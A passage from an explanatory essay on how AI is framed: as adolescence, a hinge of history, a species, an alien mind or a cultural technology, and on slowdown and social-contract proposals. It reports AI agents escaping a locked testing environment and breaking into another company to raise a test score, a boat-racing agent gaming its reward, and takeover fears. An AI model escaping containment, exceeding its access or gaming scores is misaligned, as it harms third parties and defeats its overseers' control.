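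The framing also obscures who creates the risk and who bears it. Amodei writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which leaves out the few companies handing it over, including his own. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes a teenager who has just received the keys to a supercar, but with AI, the people building the car are taking eight billion passengers with them. Calling AI a test of "who we are as a species" makes it hard to ask whether those people agreed to the risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people have signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe.

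### Is it inevitable?

Amodei's version depends most on the idea of inevitability. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, or even once they learned to control fire. His reasons are that the recipe is very simple, that if one company doesn't build it "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

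The point about other companies shows that one company can't prevent AI by stopping alone, but it leaves open whether all of them could by stopping together. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes this as a coordination problem, which can be very hard to solve but doesn't make the outcome inevitable. In its description, everyone might privately think the race is madness, while nobody wants to be the one urging caution as the others surge ahead.

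Amodei's point about authoritarian countries is stronger and has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. But no country has openly pursued human cloning, even though scientists cloned a sheep thirty years ago. Cloning people offers little money or military power, whereas AI offers a lot of both. Countries can show restraint, but for a technology as valuable as AI, that probably requires a way to catch those that cheat.

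Karpf (2026) rejects the word "inevitable" in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money. The word is also convenient for someone in Amodei's position, because it is hard to blame a company for something that would have happened anyway. Quartz described Amodei's warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

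In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that AI is inevitable may also be self-fulfilling, because companies that are sure their rivals will never stop have a strong reason to keep going themselves.

### The hinge of history

All these images rest on the assumption that the present matters far more than most other periods. Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." In a 2015 talk, he suggested that this might be the most critical period in the history of the *universe*. If humans are the only intelligent beings, they could found a galaxy-spanning civilization that lasts for billions of years, or they "could blow it". MacAskill notes that Parfit asserts the claim in his written work without arguing for it.

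Parfit had allowed a few centuries, but Karnofsky argued in his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century* that the decisive century could be this one, because AI might speed up growth and science enough to put a galaxy-wide civilization within reach. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100.

MacAskill objected to this kind of claim in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and developed the objection in his 2020 paper. He calls a time influential if a person who cares about the long-run future can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as stakes. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, wouldn't count as influential.

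If civilization lasts for *N* centuries, only one of them is the most influential, and before looking at any evidence, MacAskill gives each century the same chance, 1/*N*. If civilization lasts ten million years, *N* is 100,000 and our century starts with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 1 in 10 would require evidence about 11,000 times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it isn't. A good medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that the arguments about AI provide a factor anywhere near 11,000, because they are informal and concern the future.

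He finds the claim suspicious as well as unlikely. If you deal a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if you conclude that you live at the most important moment in history, you should suspect your reasoning. People have thought so before. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He was partly right, since the empire that followed set the pattern for two millennia of Chinese government, but few people today would call that moment the hinge of history.

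Ord replied in the comments under the post. He thought MacAskill's argument depended mostly on giving every century an equal starting chance, and that this was the wrong choice because some decisive events, such as human extinction or the permanent fixing of humanity's values, can happen only once. Such an event can happen in a later century only if it hasn't already happened, so early centuries should get more weight.

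Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Suppose every century has the same unknown chance of a decisive event, and all values of that chance are equally plausible to begin with. After *n* centuries without such an event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has been around for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002. Ord then suggested measuring history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance for the coming century rises to about 1 in 20. (A slightly different version of the rule halves both figures.)

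The table also shows how the same evidence would change each starting point, using a factor of 100, which MacAskill suggested as a rough upper limit.

| Starting assumption | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 centuries are equal | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

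MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person who ever lived would have had to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three quarters, even though one of them has to be. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one person being strong doesn't prevent another from being strong. He added that MacAskill's method "proves too much", because it implies that there is almost no chance of extinction in the next century, whatever the evidence.

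Ord and MacAskill were partly talking about different things. Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill was asking whether people today have more influence than anyone else ever will. A decisive event could happen this century without anyone being able to do much about it. Ord's approach seems better for judging how dangerous the period is, though his 1 in 20 estimate depends heavily on the choice to count lives.

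Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different weakness. Nobody knows *N*, and it's a mistake to work out the average *N* and then divide 1 by it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 100,000 centuries remain, including this one. The average is about 90,000, which suggests a tiny starting chance. But the right method is to average 1/*N* itself:

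0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.1

The answer is about 10%, because if only one century is left, it is automatically the most influential one left. MacAskill avoids this result by considering only futures in which humanity survives and grows very large. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject. Parfit called the present a hinge because our survival is in doubt, but on MacAskill's definition, learning that we live at the hinge would mean we were safe from extinction for a very long time.

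In the table, the same evidence leads to estimates from 0.1% to 84%, so a confident figure for the "most important century" mostly reflects its author's starting assumptions. People can ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century without ranking it against other centuries. MacAskill put the probability of the hinge claim between 0.1% and 1%, but allowed that even 0.1% might justify spending a lot to prevent extinction. His main practical concern was whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for a more influential time. Money invested at 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, though it would be useful only if people were still alive to spend it.

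### From a rite of passage to a speed limit

AI companies began to talk seriously about slowing down in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic said a global slowdown in the most advanced AI would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

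A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools in case they are ever needed, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

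In September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm than the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He still thought the pause many people called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

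His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The November sequel describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a voluntary first step. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where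 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

After the September essay, Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h when, in his view, the only sensible thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after reading about the 14 days, he changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

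A rough calculation, not Häggström's own, suggests that his first guess was good for the proposed law. If each generation of AI takes four months and development stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow the car from 90 to about 81 km/h, and a 90-day wait would slow it to about 52. The real effect would be smaller because other work continues during the wait. The underlying speed is also rising. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

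A speed limit suits the image of adolescence, since many places restrict new drivers. But the September plan resembles teenagers issuing their own licenses, which is roughly Karpf's objection to it. He thinks Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. They would depend on Anthropic's backers if those backers paid them well, and they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the people around them earn. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to accept them. The November essay partly answers this objection by calling for a law that would require evaluators, though Amodei is still helping to write the rules for his own company.

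Amodei can consistently call AI inevitable and ask for a slower pace if "inevitable" means only that somebody would build it eventually. An event that became inevitable with the transistor, or with fire, could come in 2027 or 2077. But in January he used the word to support a much stronger claim, that even "substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable" and that the most he could see was "a slight moderation". In June he thought the country of geniuses was a year or two away, so the extra year or two he wanted in September would be a substantial slowdown, roughly doubling the wait.

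Amodei still says that stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable". The feasibility argument is weaker than it was in January, because if evaluators can check that a company has waited 90 days, they could presumably check that it has waited a year. A longer wait would be a greater burden and give rivals more reason to cheat, so it would be harder to agree on, but the difference is one of degree. Whether a pause is desirable is a matter of judgment. He bases his on the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first and his belief that people can build it safely. In the November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

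## A new species or an alien mind

Adolescence and the singularity describe something that happens to humanity. Several people who build AI prefer to describe AI itself as a newcomer that people will have to live with, and have called it a species, a tiger cub, a creature and an alien mind. All these images draw on the fact that companies train AI models instead of designing them part by part. Another group of scholars mostly accepts this but concludes that models are more like libraries and markets than newcomers.

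### From digital species to humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, became head of Microsoft AI in March 2024. A month later, Suleyman (2024) told a TED audience that his six-year-old nephew had asked him what an AI was. Suleyman replied that it was clever software that had read most of the internet and could talk about anything, and the boy asked, "So like a person then?" His usual answers, such as that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam, then felt defensive to him, and he proposed thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species".

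His reason was that people fully control mere tools, whereas AI systems converse, remember, make simple plans and can act by themselves if people let them. But he asked the audience not to take the image too literally, and by the end of the talk he said that AI "isn't a new species at all", because it distills everything people have created. McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, found the framing evocative but probably premature.

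TED's head, Chris Anderson, then pointed out that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds. Suleyman agreed that this was a weakness of the image. He said AI will reproduce by itself only if engineers build in that ability, and he thought they shouldn't. If engineers control whether AI reproduces, it is closer to a domesticated crop than to a species evolving in the wild. Companies also decide which models survive, much as farmers choose which seed to keep.

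Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, asked for "a subordinate, controllable AI" that would mostly specialize in fields such as medicine and have limited freedom to act. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would accept less capability in return for more control. Suleyman no longer used the word "species", but he promised to keep humanity "at the top of the food chain", a metaphor that still treats AI as a living thing.

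Suleyman's description of AI as a "species" is hard to reconcile with his position that it should be controllable. If AI resembles a species in having interests of its own, somebody has to justify keeping it subordinate, and if it has no interests, "species" is the wrong word. Control is also still an aim, since he wrote that nobody he had met could say how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter.

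### A tiger cub and a creature in the dark

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that we are like someone with "this really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. In the same interview, he put the chance of AI taking over at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

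Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub to help people understand the situation emotionally, and the comparison does convey why something harmless today might not stay harmless. But people know what tiger cubs become because they have seen adult tigers, and nobody has seen what AI will become. A more capable model also exists only if a company decides to train one, whereas a cub grows up as long as someone feeds it.

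Hinton used a different image in 2023, when he said that it sometimes seemed as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. But models produce good English because they learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, which makes the comparison to aliens less apt.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He recalled being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find a creature. His evidence included a jump in signs of "situational awareness" in a new Claude model, meaning that it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI. He compared this to a newly made hammer saying that it is a hammer.

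Clark later explained that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is self-aware. It requires only that something very complicated is happening inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. That makes the claim easier to defend, but it also removes most of the meaning from "creature". AI could be a complicated machine that its makers can't predict, rather than a mysterious creature or a simple, predictable machine.

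### Grown more than designed

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed" because it comes from repeating one simple optimization step a vast number of times.

A language model is an enormous formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program gives the model some text and has it predict the next word. It then measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

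new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A toy model has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. It should turn 2 into 6, but the weight starts at 1, so it outputs 2. The squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to the weight is −16, so raising the weight will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. The next step brings the output to 5.84, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3.

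Nobody programmed the model to multiply by three, but anyone can see from the finished weight that it does. When a model has billions of weights that affect one another, engineers can look at every number and still not know what most of them are for. After this stage, companies usually train the model further by having it attempt tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Again, people write the scoring method but not the skills the model develops.

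Pachocki compares studying such a system to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, but nobody can fully describe how it works. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people running them.

Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We mustn't be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI", is a Chinese commentary that responds to Pachocki's essay with an old story from the *Liezi*. A craftsman named Yan Shi shows King Mu a puppet that sings, dances and flirts with the king's concubines. The king is furious and wants to kill him, so Yan Shi takes the puppet apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The commentary recommends opening up AI in the same way. In the original story, the king then removes the puppet's heart and finds that it can't speak, and removes its liver and finds that it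 can't see. The craftsman gave each of these parts a job, but nobody assigned jobs to the numbers inside a trained model, so the remedy works much less well on the kind of system Pachocki describes.

Pachocki draws two conclusions from the way AI is made. The first is that its intelligence isn't directly comparable to ours, so it could become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. The uneven abilities of today's models fit this well. The second is that nobody can assume AI holds human principles or would apply them to new situations as a person would.

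This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't show that AI *is* unlike us. Birds and bats evolved their wings separately, and both can fly. Pachocki's reasons would be just as strong without the word "alien", which he uses only once outside the title, near the end, where he warns against leaving humans behind an "alien intellect exceeding our own".

### "Supernatural" in French

Two days after the essay appeared, the journal Le Grand Continent published a French translation. Puel (2026) gave it the headline *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre* ("A supernatural intelligence has arrived on earth"). The original title appears only in the introduction.

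An alien would be strange but still part of nature, and scientists could study it. Something supernatural is beyond the laws of nature, so there would be little point in the experiments and safety standards that Pachocki asks for. "Has arrived" turns his forecast about the next few years into something that has already happened. The phrase also leaves out who made the intelligence, although Pachocki leads research at one of the companies making it.

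The French introduction describes AI as "plus intégrée que prévu" ("more integrated than expected"), apparently a mistranslation of "grown more than designed". Readers who stopped there would have learned that AI is mysterious but not why. Wallstreetcn's Chinese report, *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, stayed closer to the original. It translated "alien" as 异星, "of another planet", and described AI as something people had raised rather than built, a verb that implies an active human role.

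### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that all these images share the mistake of presenting large models primarily as intelligent agents.

Cultural technologies, in this sense, are things like writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, coordinate large numbers of people by compressing what they know into something simpler. The price of bread, for example, is useful to a buyer because it leaves out nearly everything about the wheat harvest, which the buyer doesn't need to know.

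On this view, a large model does something similar with human culture. It compresses a huge body of text and images into statistical patterns that people can use to summarize, translate or recombine the material. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings the company used to train it. Shalizi (2025) describes such models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

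Farrell and colleagues also explain why a model might seem like a mind when it isn't one. People have always passed on information through invented characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to "Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". People also readily talk about markets and states as if they had wishes.

Farrell and colleagues write that thinking of models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases" their potential impact, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the social upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi suggest that the singularity began two hundred years ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is another stage of it. They think AI may prove comparable to markets, bureaucracy and democracy.

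Someone can reject the idea that AI is an alien mind and still expect it to be a historical turning point, though not necessarily a fast one. Printing with movable type spread through Europe from the 1450s, but the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, which Farrell and colleagues attribute partly to print, came more than two centuries later.

### Human text and unintended behavior

Each view captures part of how companies train models. Learning to predict human text produces something that resembles a cultural technology. Training on scored tasks can produce behavior that nobody specified or wanted.

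Pachocki's account of how to make AI behave well supports the cultural view. One of the two methods he describes relies on what a model has absorbed from human writing, for instance by steering it toward the better-behaved part of that writing. This method would not work on a real alien, which would not have absorbed human writing. He adds that the effect can wear off, because a model trained enough on very hard goals may learn to bend its good principles to reach them.

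The cultural view is harder to reconcile with discovery. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), by Gopnik and two colleagues, set out an early version of this view and concluded that language models help people find what is already known but "are not innovators themselves". That conclusion is hard to maintain in late 2026, even allowing for Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written.

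*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses an older case, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in the board game Go. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. It had found the move by playing against itself, not by imitating people. AlphaGo wasn't a language model, but companies now also train language models by trial and error.

The Hugging Face incident is another difficulty. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were no more agents than library card catalogs were, but in this incident a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test environment and into other companies' computers to get a better score. Pachocki adds that the swarm kept to one human rule, not to trick people into giving it access, while breaking the spirit of others it had learned. The agents had picked up some human norms, which makes them look less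 alien, but they applied them as hardly any person would.

But unintended behavior doesn't prove there is a mind behind it. Clark's favorite example is a program that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was learning to play a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it could score more points by hitting the same targets repeatedly. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model optimizing for a confusing reward. If he is right, the comparison weakens his description of AI as a creature, because few people would call the boat one.

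Institutions also do things that nobody intended. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and so allowed the buildup of instabilities that led to the 2008 crisis. A company can pursue profit for decades without having a mind, so the social-technology view could accommodate the Hugging Face incident by comparing models to companies instead of card catalogs. Whether the swarm really wanted a better score probably matters little to the companies it broke into. But the comparison would require admitting that models can act in pursuit of goals, which is hard to reconcile with the Knight Institute essay's claim that it is a "category error" to see them as "self-motivated agents in the making".

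The two sides disagree less about the technology than their language suggests. Farrell and Shalizi grant that much of what happens inside a model is opaque, and that some of its internal representations may not match any human concept. Farrell and colleagues also accept that an artificial agent is possible in principle, though in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from being one.

### What the newcomer is owed, and who answers for it

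Taken literally, the images have very different implications.

| Image | What people might owe it | Who answers for the harm it does | How people live with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species | Decent treatment, as with animals | Whoever breeds it | By domesticating it or competing with it |
| Tiger cub | Humane care | Its keeper | By caging it or not raising it |
| Alien mind | Perhaps what we owe a person | The alien | By negotiating or defending themselves |
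| Cultural technology | Nothing, though its sources may deserve payment | Its owners and users | By building institutions around it |

How a model was trained settles very little about its moral status. A model that has learned from diaries and novels can write convincingly about pain whether or not it feels any, so what it says about itself is weak evidence. But learning from human text doesn't rule out feelings either. Clark can set the question aside when he discusses safety, because a dangerous system is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. But anyone deciding whether it is acceptable to delete a model or put it to work has to consider it. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. If these agents were alien minds, a large workforce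 would be working without consent or pay.

Huxiu's commentary makes the best criticism of what "grown" implies about responsibility. It argues that the word turns engineers into gardeners, who are only partly to blame for what nature does, even though people choose the data, the measure of error, the optimization method and the computing budget, and decide when to release the model. The commentary supports China keeping up its pace, so it has a reason to play down the danger, but it is right about these choices. Pachocki himself writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has chosen to put other research first. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, takes this as proof that companies can steer what AI becomes good at.

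Growing something dangerous is a weak excuse for the harm it causes. English common law has long held the keeper of a tiger liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub therefore implies more responsibility for AI companies than the comparison to arriving aliens does, since nobody on Earth would be to blame for an alien landing.

The species metaphor gives the least reason for optimism about humans and AI living together. Humans have driven many other large animals to extinction, and the species that have multiplied alongside us are mostly ones we eat or put to work. This history would be a good reason not to create AI if it were going to become the more capable species. Clark has also imagined people wandering into parts of the internet and finding "a hundred thousand aliens there", talking in languages people don't understand and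 trading in currencies designed for machines.

Farrell and colleagues look instead to the institutions that made earlier technologies tolerable, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banking. Pachocki asks for something similar, despite the title of his piece. He wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce, which would be rules for companies rather than terms of peace with an alien. But he wants them in place before companies train much more capable models, whereas the older institutions often came after the damage. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of its banks had failed.

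## An Intelligence Age that needs a new social contract

In 2024 Sam Altman argued that AI opens a new age of history. In 2026 OpenAI added that this age needs a new social contract, meaning a new understanding of what citizens, companies and governments owe one another. Altman thinks superintelligence calls for reform on a scale similar to the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reforms in response to the Great Depression.

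### Naming an age

Altman named the age in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of September 2024 that Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* reprints in full. He writes that technology took humanity from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then the Industrial Age, and that computing power, energy and human will lead from there to the Intelligence Age. He explains the new age in three words, "deep learning worked". He thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; three thousand days after the essay would be December 2032. The phrase also appears in the title of Morris's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away* (2024).

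Scholars usually name ages long after they end. Christian Thomsen, a Danish museum curator, popularized the term "Stone Age" in the early 19th century as a way to sort old tools. People who name an age as it begins have a mixed record. Journalists announced the Atomic Age in 1945, but nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity.

Like Amodei's "adolescence", the word "age" leaves out the few companies that own the leading models. Listing the ages in sequence also suggests that each improves on the last. That is mostly true in the very long run, but many early farmers appear from their skeletons to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. Altman writes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter would find our prosperity unimaginable. He is probably right, but lamplighters did not live long enough to share in that prosperity.

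In the 2024 essay, Altman's remedy for inequality is to build more chips and power plants. Otherwise, he argues, AI will be scarce, "mostly a tool for rich people", and a cause of wars. He proposes no taxes, benefits or labor laws, and expects most jobs to change more slowly than people think. Nineteen months later, his company was proposing taxes on those who gain most from AI.

### Twenty ideas and their ancestors

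OpenAI published the 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. In a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI writes that after industrialization, the Progressive Era (the American reform movement of about 1890 to 1920) and the New Deal "helped modernize the social contract" with labor protections, safety standards, safety nets and wider access to education. OpenAI says superintelligence will require "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when those people use AI. OpenAI also concedes that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

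The full list is in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. OpenAI doesn't say which past law each idea resembles, so the matches below are only the closest available.

| OpenAI's proposal | Closest American precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of a 32-hour week at full pay | Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938, which required overtime pay after 44 hours a week, and later 40 | Employers would volunteer |
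| A formal say for workers in how employers use AI | Wagner Act, 1935, which protected unions and made employers bargain with them | Employers would have to listen, but not to bargain |
| Higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps on automated labor | Constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax, 1913 | OpenAI gives no rates |
| Cash, training and wage insurance that expand when job losses pass a threshold | Unemployment insurance, 1935 | Aid would grow automatically |
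| Benefits that follow workers from job to job | Social Security pensions, 1935 | Health care and training would follow them too |
| A "right to AI", with free or cheap access | Rural electrification, from 1935 | Farmers' cooperatives owned many of the power lines, but companies would still own the AI |
| Audits of the most powerful models | Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Audits would cover only a few companies |
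| A Public Wealth Fund that pays returns to every citizen | None in either era; Alaska's oil fund, 1976, is similar | OpenAI leaves open who pays |

The older laws on hours and unions set requirements for employers. On the same subjects, OpenAI mostly suggests incentives, trials and consultation. It would, however, eventually require audits for models that pose national security risks.

The wealth fund is the most original proposal. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of equities, so most people gain little when AI companies rise in value. He adds that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund never sold its shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27.

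Politicians have shown interest in something similar. In June 2026, President Trump said of the public and the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

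If five AI companies were worth $1 trillion each, the fund's 5% stake would be worth $250 billion, or roughly $735 for each of 340 million Americans. A 4% return would pay each person about $29 a year. Ten years of Altman's share tax would raise the payment to about $130 a year. Neither amount would come close to replacing a wage unless the companies became vastly more valuable. OpenAI expects enormous growth, but people who lose their jobs early would need help before that growth arrived. Public ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate the companies leniently, because it would lose money whenever it delayed one of their products.

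### Two popes called Leo

Robert Prevost became Pope Leo XIV in May 2025. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals he had chosen the name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* ("Of new things") addressed the condition of industrial workers. He said the Church now faced another industrial revolution and developments in AI, which posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor.

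A year later, the pope signed his own letter, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. Bordoni's *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* reports that when he presented it, he called the present an "epochal turning point" comparable to the upheaval Leo XIII had faced, and warned against technologies that foster domination, exclusion and war.

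Leo XIV and OpenAI use the same historical comparison but draw different lessons from it. OpenAI takes superintelligence as given and asks how to share the proceeds. Leo XIV, who does not sell AI, also asks what people should use it for. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII went further on unions than OpenAI does by defending workers' right to form them. He also argued that wealth carries social responsibilities and criticized both unrestricted capitalism and revolutionary socialism, according to ACU's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*.

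A pope can't pass labor laws, but other people can use what he writes. ACU gives the example of the Australian judge H. B. Higgins, who drew on *Rerum Novarum* in 1907 when he set out the principles of a fair living wage. That was 16 years after the letter, which itself came more than a century after the first factories. Leo XIV has been much quicker, publishing his encyclical three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

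### Engels' pause

OpenAI writes that earlier transitions "ultimately created more prosperity", provided that governments made the right choices. In Britain, that prosperity took a long time to arrive. In 2009 Robert Allen compared the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages (wages adjusted for prices).

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
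| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen called the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English factory workers. A 12% wage rise over 60 years is about 0.2% a year, which few workers would have noticed. Meanwhile the rate of profit roughly doubled. Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so workers eventually got most of their share, but someone who entered a mill in 1790 probably died before wages began to rise quickly.

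Historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark, who uses different price data, finds that wages rose sooner and further, which would make the pause shorter or milder.

Allen's explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's argument, because laws play only a small role in it. In his model, new technology made capital more profitable, and owners put their profits into more mills and machines. Once this investment had caught up with the technology, wages rose along with productivity. British wages were growing well before most working men could vote. So markets may have ended the pause largely by themselves, though this took two generations.

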